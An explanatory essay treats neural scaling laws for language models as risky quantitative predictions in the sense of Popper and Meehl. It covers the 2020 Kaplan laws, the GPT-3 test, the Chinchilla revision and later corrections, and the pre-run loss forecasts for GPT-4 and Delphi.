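# Neural scaling laws as risky quantitative predictions

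## What makes a prediction risky, and what a scaling law predicts

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources spent on training it. Researchers fit the formula to a series of small training runs, then use it to predict the performance of a much larger one. Developers of large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, rely on these predictions because they can rarely afford to repeat their biggest runs. As Mlodozeniec and Frei note in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the formulas shape decisions about a model's architecture and how to divide the computing budget.

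A scaling law gives a number for a training run that nobody has carried out yet, and that number can turn out wrong. The belief that larger models do better is a much weaker claim, because any improvement, however small, is consistent with it. How much credit a correct number deserves is an old question in the philosophy of science, and the answer depends on what other results were possible.

### Risk, according to Popper and Meehl

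The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, asked what separates Einstein's theory of gravitation from astrology or from the psychology of Alfred Adler. Adler's followers found confirmation everywhere. When Popper told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory, Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun appear slightly displaced. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919 and might have found no displacement. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning one that we would have expected to fail had we not known the theory. A theory is riskier the more outcomes it rules out.

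Popper added in a footnote that about half of Einstein's effect also follows from classical physics, if one treats light as a stream of projectiles. Both theories therefore predicted that light would bend, and only the size of the bend could distinguish them.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, thought that most predictions in psychology, like "the light will bend", gave a direction but not an amount. A typical one is that group A will score higher than group B. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that this test is far too easy to pass. Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything, so a large enough sample will nearly always reveal a difference. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest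 in woodworking, showed a statistically significant relationship. If someone matched theories to experiments at random, the difference would go the predicted way about half the time. A worthless theory thus has roughly an even chance of success, and better measurement does not lower that chance.

In physics, better measurement has the opposite effect. A physical theory usually predicts a value, or at least "a form of function (with parameters to be fitted)", and more precise instruments narrow the range of results consistent with that prediction. In Meehl's distinction, a scaling law belongs with physical theories. It starts as a form of function, and once researchers have fitted its constants, it predicts a single value for the next run.

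Meehl's remedy was to ask for numbers with a narrow tolerance or, where a theory cannot yield them, ranges and curve shapes. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) illustrates this with a made-up weather theory. If Meehl forecasts rain sometime in April, nobody is impressed when it rains. Forecasting seven days of rain is a little better, and naming the seven days is better still. If Meehl also forecasts the inches of rain for each day and gets them about right, the theory "must have a lot going for it."

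In 1990 Meehl turned this intuition into a score. The psychologist Ladislas Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the formulas:

index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (deviation / Spielraum)

intolerance = 1 − (tolerance / Spielraum)

The *Spielraum*, German for room to move, is the range of outcomes that seemed possible without the theory. The tolerance is the width of the interval that the theory allows, and the deviation is the distance by which the result misses that interval. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a reader's summary of Meehl's 1990 paper of the same name, illustrates the index with an outcome that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the Spielraum is 2. One theory predicts a value above 0, another predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3, and the result is 0.4. The vague theory was right, and its index is 1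 × 0.5 = 0.5. The precise theory was wrong by 0.1, but its index is higher, at 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Meehl accepted this consequence because he thought a near miss by a precise theory was worth more than a correct prediction by a vague one.

*Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences* (Hogarty, 2000) tested the index on simulated data and found that a prediction's precision affects the score far more than its accuracy does. A narrow forecast can therefore miss badly and still score well, a weakness that matters for scaling laws.

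### Loss, compute and the floor

Most scaling laws for language models predict a quantity called the loss. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that follows had probability p, the penalty is −ln p. The loss is the average penalty on text outside the model's training data, so a lower loss is better. Its unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. One that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

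Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.95 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations. For ordinary language models, C is roughly 6ND, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training procedure corrects the model. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

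In its simplest form the law is

L = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss and E, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the small runs. Another common version has separate terms for N and D. The constant E is the irreducible loss, a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches. Some floor is to be expected, because no reader, however good, can know exactly how a sentence will go on. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. The exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. With b = 0.15, a tenfold increase in compute leaves 71% of the reducible loss in place, and halving it takes about a hundred times more compute.

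Accounts of scaling laws often describe them as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. That is true only of the reducible loss. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log a − b log C

which is a straight line with slope −b. The loss itself gives a curve. Its slope on the same axes is −b(L − E)/L, which flattens as the loss nears the floor. If E is 1.7 and b is 0.15, the slope is −0.056 where the loss is 2.7 and only −0.019 where the loss is 1.95. Anyone who lays a ruler along the raw losses will read off too small an exponent and will also, far enough out, forecast a loss beneath the floor.

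Both errors occur in practice. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) examined Pythia, a public family of language models, and found that a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error on models not used in the fit from 22% to 5.9%, and from 22% to 10% for a second set of Pythia models trained on text with duplicates removed.

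But nobody can observe the floor E directly. It is fitted together with the other two constants, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in E distorts the exponent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent fitted to a single set of runs changed with the upper limit that the researchers placed on E. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, also stress that an exponent describes only one family of models over the interval in which it was measured.

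### What a one percent error is worth

Suppose a developer has fitted a law with E = 1.7, and the largest run in the fit has a loss of 2.7, so its reducible loss is 1.0. The developer plans a run with 10,000 times as much compute. If b is 0.15, the reducible loss will fall to 10,000^(−0.15) = 0.251, and the loss to 1.951. If b is 0.14, the reducible loss will be 0.275 and the loss 1.975. The two forecasts differ by only 0.024 nats, or 1.2% of the loss.

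The error is considerable when converted to compute. Suppose the forecast loss is 1.951 and the developer measures 1.975 at the end of the run. Solving the forecast formula for C shows that a loss of 1.975 should have required about 5,400 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The developer used 10,000 times, which is about 1.85 times as much compute as the formula gives for that loss.

That factor is the compute-equivalent error. In general,

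compute-equivalent error = [(measured L − E) / (forecast L − E)]^(1/b)

with E and b taken from the forecast. (Measured along the curve with b = 0.14, the same gap comes to a factor of 1.93, so one has to say which curve one is using.) Mlodozeniec and Frei likewise state the disagreement between rival fits as a ratio of compute.

The formula also explains why a percentage of the loss makes the miss look small. Most of the loss is the floor, which both forecasts share, so the gap of 0.024 nats is 1.2% of the loss but 9.6% of the reducible loss. The exponent magnifies the gap further. Since 1/b is 6.7, a ratio of 1.096 becomes 1.096^6.7, or 1.85. As models approach the floor, the same percentage of the loss becomes a larger share of the reducible loss, so the percentage understates the miss even more. The percentage also depends on the choice of unit. In perplexity the two outcomes are 7.04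 and 7.21, and the miss doubles to 2.4%.

The conversion is only as accurate as the fitted floor and exponent it uses. Still, developers pay for compute, and a factor of 1.85 in the budget of a very large run is a great deal of money. Small errors in loss can also affect forecasts based on it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used predicted losses to forecast models' accuracy on a task and found the result very sensitive to slight errors in the loss.

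### Rivals, and how severe a test is

A forecast also needs something to beat. The laziest rival is that nothing will change, so that the next model has the same loss as the last. A better one is a straight line in log compute: each tenfold increase takes off the same number of nats as before. In the developer's case, a line that starts at the largest fitted run with the same slope as the law gives these forecasts:

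| Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | No further change | Straight line in log compute | Power law with a floor (b = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.700 | 2.596 | 2.601 |
| 10 times | 2.700 | 2.355 | 2.408 |
| 10,000 times | 2.700 | 1.318 | 1.951 |

At double the compute, the straight line and the scaling law differ by only 0.005 nats, so a correct forecast there is almost no evidence for the law over the line. At 10,000 times the compute, the line has fallen far below the floor, and one measurement can distinguish between them.

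The rivals also supply a sensible Spielraum for Meehl's index. At 10,000 times the compute, the range between their predictions is 1.32 to 2.70 nats. This is fairer than a range of 0 to 10.8 nats, which is too wide because the small runs already make much of it implausible. "The loss will fall" allows every value between the two rivals, so its intolerance and index are both zero. A forecast of 1.951 ± 0.02 has an intolerance of 0.97, and a measured loss of 1.975 gives an index of 0.97. But a measured loss of 2.2 would still give an index of 0.81, although the compute-equivalent error would be a factor of nearly 100. The index is therefore good for identifying which forecasts were risky, but the compute-equivalent error is a better guide to how accurate they were.

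Some rivals are stronger than these two. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* also fitted curves to 221 published training runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to forecast 24 larger models. A power law was off by only 1.34% on average, but a quite different formula, quadratic in the logarithms, was off by 0.79%.

The value of a successful forecast also depends on when the researchers made it. A fit to known points is the weakest test, because the researchers choose the formula, the constants and often which runs to leave out after seeing the results. A good fit then shows that a power law can describe the runs, much as Adler could describe the child.

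A held-out run is a harder test. Researchers fit the law only to smaller runs and compare its forecast with a larger one, so the law can fail. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models of particle physics data, and trained the five test models only after the fit. These models used up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run, and the worst forecast was off by 0.66%. (With the floor and exponent of the developer's example, an error of that size would correspond to a factor of about 1.4 in compute, but the particle physics law has its own constants.) However, outsiders usually hear of held-out runs only afterwards. A researcher who has seen the large run can try several formulas and report the one that worked, and a failed forecast may never be published.

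A pre-registered forecast, made public before the run has finished, rules out both escapes and is the most severe of these tests, whether or not passing it supports the theory behind the curve. A failure can still be explained away, because, as Meehl pointed out in 1978, every theory needs auxiliary assumptions to yield a prediction, and any of them may be at fault. A scaling-law forecast depends on the large run following the same recipe as the small ones, with the same kind of data and a comparable training schedule. If the loss comes in too high, the developer can always blame the schedule. A forecaster who wants full credit should therefore publish the recipe along with the number, and say beforehand how large a miss would count as failure. The size of the extrapolation also matters, since a public forecast for a run with twice the compute is less risky than a held-out test at 10,000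 times the compute.

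## The 2020 scaling law, the GPT-3 test and the exponent revised in 2022

Researchers measured scaling laws before large language models made them famous. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data. In all four areas the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Most theoretical work predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were generally between 0.07 and 0.35, and about 0.066 for models that predict the next word. Two quite different designs of word model had almost the same exponent, and a better design lowered the error at every data size without changing the exponent.

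On the largest datasets, some models did worse than the curve predicted. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor training settings, searched for better ones and closed much of the gap. That is sensible engineering, but it also makes the law harder to refute, because a failed prediction can be blamed on the settings.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) expressed error as a function of both data and model size, with a power-law term for each and a floor. To test this formula, they fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then forecast the error of all the larger combinations. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the forecasts were 4.5% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on a language model,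 the average forecast error was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made such measurements for the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Nearly all of them worked at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one resource was in short supply, the loss followed a simple power law in that resource:

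L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the last formula, C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the formula assumes that the developer divides the compute optimally between N and D. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%.

None of these formulas includes a constant for the minimum loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data and left it out, although they pointed out that the curves must level off at some point.

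They also asked how to divide a growing compute budget, and found that the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Most of the increase goes to model size because larger models learn more from each token. They reach a lower loss on the same number of tokens and need fewer tokens to reach any particular loss. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that this split looks odd at first, since the loss falls faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076).

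Kaplan and colleagues then calculated where their own laws would contradict each other. If D grows only as about C^0.26, the loss can fall no faster than roughly C^(−0.03) under the data law, but it falls as C^(−0.05) under the compute law. With enough compute, the loss predicted by the compute law is therefore lower than the data law makes possible. They estimated that the two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At least one of the laws had to fail at or before that point. They also conjectured that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the floor.

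Researchers rarely say in advance where their theory will break, but Kaplan and colleagues did. The contradiction they identified also pointed towards the later correction. According to their fits, a developer should increase D as N^0.74 to avoid overfitting. If the model reads each token once, C then grows as N^1.74, so N grows as C^0.57. This exponent is much closer to the value other researchers found in 2022 than to 0.73. But Kaplan and colleagues thought the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away and kept 0.73 as their advice.

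### What GPT-3 tested

Four months later, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported a much larger training run. It introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, roughly a third of the compute at which the 2020 scaling laws were supposed to contradict each other.

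The GPT-3 paper reports that loss continued to follow the power law for two more orders of magnitude in compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure". This was a real success for the law, because Kaplan and colleagues had published it before the results came out, and the curve could have flattened at any point in that range.

However, with an exponent of 0.05, a "slight" departure from the curve can correspond to a large error in compute. A loss 1% above the curve is equivalent to an error in compute by a factor of 1.01^20, or 1.22, and a loss 3% above it to a factor of 1.8. The test also did little to distinguish a power law from its nearest rival, a straight line in log compute. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, a power law with this exponent lowers the loss to 79% of its starting value, and a straight line with the same initial slope lowers it to 77%. Starting from 2.2 nats, the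 forecasts are 1.75 and 1.69. In addition, the 2020 constants were fitted to one collection of web text, whereas filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. The result was therefore a test of the trend's shape and slope more than of any single published number.

GPT-3 also left the advice about model size untested. OpenAI followed that advice, training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". If the resulting loss lies on the curve, the recipe works as well at large scale as at small scale, but another use of the same compute might still have worked better. Testing that required training a smaller model on more text.

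### Three estimates of the best model size

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters (N) and training tokens (D) should each grow as about C^0.50, where C is training compute.

With 100 times more compute, the exponent of 0.73 gives a model 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the exponent of 0.50 gives ten times as much of both. With 10,000 times more compute, the model should be 830 times larger under the first exponent and 100 times larger under the second. The disagreement hardly matters near the scale of the fitted runs, since Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a developer can train a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size with only 20% more compute. In a long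 extrapolation, a wrong exponent wastes much more compute because it puts the model further from the best size.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes, using four different training lengths for each size. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law relating the model size N in those runs to compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50.

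Hoffmann and colleagues also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one. With a fixed budget, a larger model is trained on less text, and the lowest loss comes at an intermediate size. The losses for each budget therefore form a valley when plotted against model size. They fitted a parabola to each valley and measured how the model size at its lowest point grew with the budget, which gave an exponent of 0.49.

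Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the middle term is the cost of having a finite model, and the last term is the cost of having finite data. To find the best N for a budget C, one replaces D with C/(6N) and looks for the lowest loss. At that point

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, making the model 1% larger would save exactly as much loss as the matching 1% cut in data would add. Solving for N gives

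N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5 and the developer should increase both resources in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give an exponent of 0.46.

The three methods agree well, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experiments, because the formula is fitted to runs from the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size fell slightly below the power law at their highest compute budgets, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

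### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues puts the best model size at 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73 parameters, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. For Gopher's compute budget, this gives roughly 800 billion parameters. Gopher was therefore too small by the 2020 formula, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that it was four times too large.

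Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every comparison. It had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, and a lower perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles (7.16 against 7.75). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, and Chinchilla did worse in only four subjects.

The comparison was not perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data. With more than four times as much training text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to exams and other tasks than to the loss. They had only these two runs at large scale and no tests at intermediate scales. They also predicted only that Chinchilla would beat Gopher,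 which in Meehl's terms is a direction and not an amount. It was still a good test, because the two laws implied opposite changes to Gopher. But one win by a model a quarter of Gopher's size could not establish that the exponent is 0.50 rather than, say, 0.55.

### Why the exponents differed

Both teams had trained Transformers on web text and fitted power laws to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference in results to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run, then lower it towards zero by the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models, with a decay that took about 130 billion tokens, and had measured the losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than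 they would have been in shorter runs with a complete decay. This made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause in the way of counting. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embeddings out of N and C. Embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a large model the table is a negligible share of the parameters, but in a small one it can be most of them. Pearce and Song approximated the relation as

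total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. At a billion parameters the table adds less than 5%. At ten million it doubles the total.

Pearce and Song then used this relation to simulate the 2020 study. They assumed that the 2022 law was true, generated artificial training curves for 20 models in the size range used in 2020, counted parameters without embeddings, and fitted a power law to the best models. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with corrected constants published in 2024. The true relation was not a power law when embeddings were excluded, but it looked like one over a limited range. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect,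 in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann and colleagues had expected.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the old result at about the original compute scale and then correct one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs and two collections of web text. They started from an exponent higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88 and reached 0.73 only after adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens the model processes per parameter update.

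| Corrections so far | Exponent (OpenWebText2) | Exponent (RefinedWeb) | Growth of N for 100 times more compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: setup of 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 47 times |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 26 times |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 14 times |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10 times |

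The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left this layer's arithmetic, along with the embeddings, out of their compute estimates. The omission understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For many small compute budgets, that was longer than the best training run should have been. Small models needed extra tokens to finish warmup, so the best number of tokens started too high and then barely grew with compute. As a result, almost all additional compute seemed best used to increase model size, N. The fixed batch size had a similar effect, because small models trained at their best budgets received only a few hundred updates.

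The results are strong evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate and no decay. (Decay still lowers the loss, so developers have good reason to use it.) Both 2024 studies found that the counting was wrong, but they differ on how much this explains. Pearce and Song found that it accounts for most of the gap between the adjusted 2020 exponent, 0.73, and 0.50. Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted exponent and found that correcting the counting closes less than half of the gap. The share attributed to each correction also depends on the order in which the corrections are made. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but restored the old counting and warmup, they got 0.72, almost exactly the adjusted 2020 figure.

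All these errors were largest in the smallest runs, so they changed the slope of the fitted line, which is the exponent. An error that affected every run equally would only have shifted the line up or down.

### Mistakes in the revised law

The study of 2022 had problems of its own. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) of the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate the formula for L(N, D). They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. Their best fit differed clearly from the published one:

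| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for N | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best N for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |

The problem was visible in the confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500. The interval Besiroglu and colleagues estimated was about 50 times wider.

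One of the original team's lead researchers later confirmed the cause. The program that searched for the best constants was supposed to stop when the total error no longer improved. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped too early. The same thing happened when the team repeated the fit on resampled data to measure the uncertainty. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so the estimated uncertainty was far too small.

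The published paper made things worse by rounding β from the more exact 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a run on 100 billion tokens.

The corrections support the main conclusion of 2022. The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20, and for Gopher's compute budget they give a best size of 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's. The third method had disagreed with the other two because of a software setting, and all three agree once it is fixed.

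The new constants also show how small the difference in loss was that decided the contest. They give 2.00 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Yet a model with Chinchilla's proportions could reach 2.00 nats with about half of Gopher's compute. The correction to the floor, from 1.69 to 1.82, is several times larger than the gap between the two models. (How far different curves can fit the same runs is a question of its own.)

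Another doubt concerned the model sizes. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from the published descriptions of their layers. The counts from a standard formula differed from the reported counts for every model, by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit using the reported counts, the counts from the standard formula, and the counts from another formula that matched most of the reported values. The constants barely changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

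They then deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count, or subtracting it, was more harmful. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, and adding or subtracting up to 40 million moved α anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. This fits the diagnosis of the 2020 study, because leaving out the embeddings is roughly a subtraction and matters most for small models.

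The ratio of 20 is meant only to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Porian and colleagues note that developers now often train medium-sized models on far more text than this ratio implies, partly because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### What was refuted

The power law held, but only with a floor, a constant below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the version without a floor had to fail eventually, and both Hoffmann and colleagues and Porian and colleagues saw the loss curve bend. Pearce and Song compare the exponent of 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for the raw loss with the 0.178 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for the reducible loss, the part above the floor. They attribute the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' leaving out the floor, using small models and not counting embedding parameters.

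The exponent of 0.73 failed as a guide for large models, but Porian and colleagues could reproduce it, so it correctly described a particular series of runs with a particular way of counting. The mistake was to treat it as a property of language models in general.

That step relied on the false assumption that the small runs were about as well tuned as the large ones. Meehl would have called this an auxiliary assumption. Kaplan and colleagues had included a similar caveat in an appendix, where they wrote that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs and might have failed to tune some other setting that affects scaling.

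The success of the loss forecast may have made the problem harder to see. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the long warmup and large batches made the losses of small models too high, while leaving the last layer out of the count made their compute too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the uncorrected curve of loss against compute lies almost on top of the fully corrected one, even though their exponents for model size are 0.84 and 0.50 respectively. A loss forecast can therefore succeed even when the reasoning behind it leads to a badly wrong choice of model size.

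Blaming the tuning is also a convenient excuse when a forecast fails. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Luke Metz, then at Google, trained eight simple image classifiers of different widths and found a line that fit their results over two orders of magnitude. A network a little more than ten times wider than the largest did far worse than the line predicted. Metz then trained networks of 12 sizes at 12 learning rates, three times each, and found that wider networks need a lower learning rate. With a suitable rate, the large network came close to the original forecast. Metz had heard that OpenAI often treated a departure from a scaling law as a sign that some setting was wrong.

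The tuning explanation for the 2022 revision had consequences that researchers could check. Without such checks, any miss could be blamed on tuning and the law could never fail, which is the problem with Adler's psychology. Porian and colleagues identified the faulty settings and found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats. This showed that those runs had been badly tuned, regardless of the exponent. The corrected law then passed a held-out test on a model with 901 million parameters, although this run used only about three times as much compute as the largest in the fit. It also gave a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at more than 20,000 times the fitted compute, but the researchers knew that target in advance.

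The method is still partly circular. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well only for their fully tuned runs, and they suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning. Anyone who uses the smoothness of the curve to decide which runs are well tuned cannot also count it as evidence for the law. The tuning needs a separate check, such as a search over learning rates at several model sizes. Metz used 432 runs to find one bad setting in a small network, and notes that such a search is close to impossible for a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

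## Forecasts made before the run: GPT-4 and Delphi

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that it had forecast the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In 2026 Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model from runs with about a three-hundredth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated much further, but Marin's forecast is better evidence because outsiders can check it.

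### GPT-4's final loss

OpenAI could not afford to tune GPT-4 at full size. It therefore developed training methods that were meant to behave predictably at every scale, and the forecast was a test of those methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the power law with a floor in different notation, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. OpenAI fitted it to smaller models trained with the same methodology. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run had started, without using any of the run's partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. According to the report, the formula predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and a graph shows GPT-4's point on the fitted curve.

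Extrapolated this far, different curves give very different predictions. In the developer's example, the power law with a floor gave 1.95 nats at 10,000 times the compute, and the straight line in log compute gave 1.32. A power law without a floor that starts at the same slope gives 1.62. If GPT-4's constants were at all similar, predicting its loss accurately was a real achievement.

However, the report leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to measure that achievement. It does not give a, b, c or the size of the miss, and it states compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Readers have only the graph to judge by, and its vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word (a bit is 0.69 nats). The developer's miss of 0.024 nats, equivalent to a factor of 1.85 in compute,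 would take up less than 1% of the graph's height, and a reader could easily mistake it for an exact prediction.

Outsiders also have only OpenAI's word that the forecast came before the run. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the public learned of the forecast and its success together seven months later. Outsiders can therefore treat GPT-4 only as a held-out run, with the usual weaknesses of that test, although there is no reason to think that OpenAI misreported the order of events.

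### GPT-4's coding problems

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write programs. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that each ask for a Python function and come with tests to check the answer. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, for a suitable set of problems,

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. If the left side equals 1, the typical pass rate is e^(−1), or 37%. With a k of 0.15, say, a hundred times more compute would halve the left side and raise the typical pass rate to 61%. The formula has no floor, so with enough compute the pass rate approaches 100%.

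"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which can be far below the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 1%, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but its geometric mean is 9.5%. Developers usually publish the ordinary average for HumanEval, so the formula does not directly forecast the published score.

The formula also cannot be fitted to a problem that a model never solves, because the measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered these forecasts internally before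 training ended, using only information from before training began.

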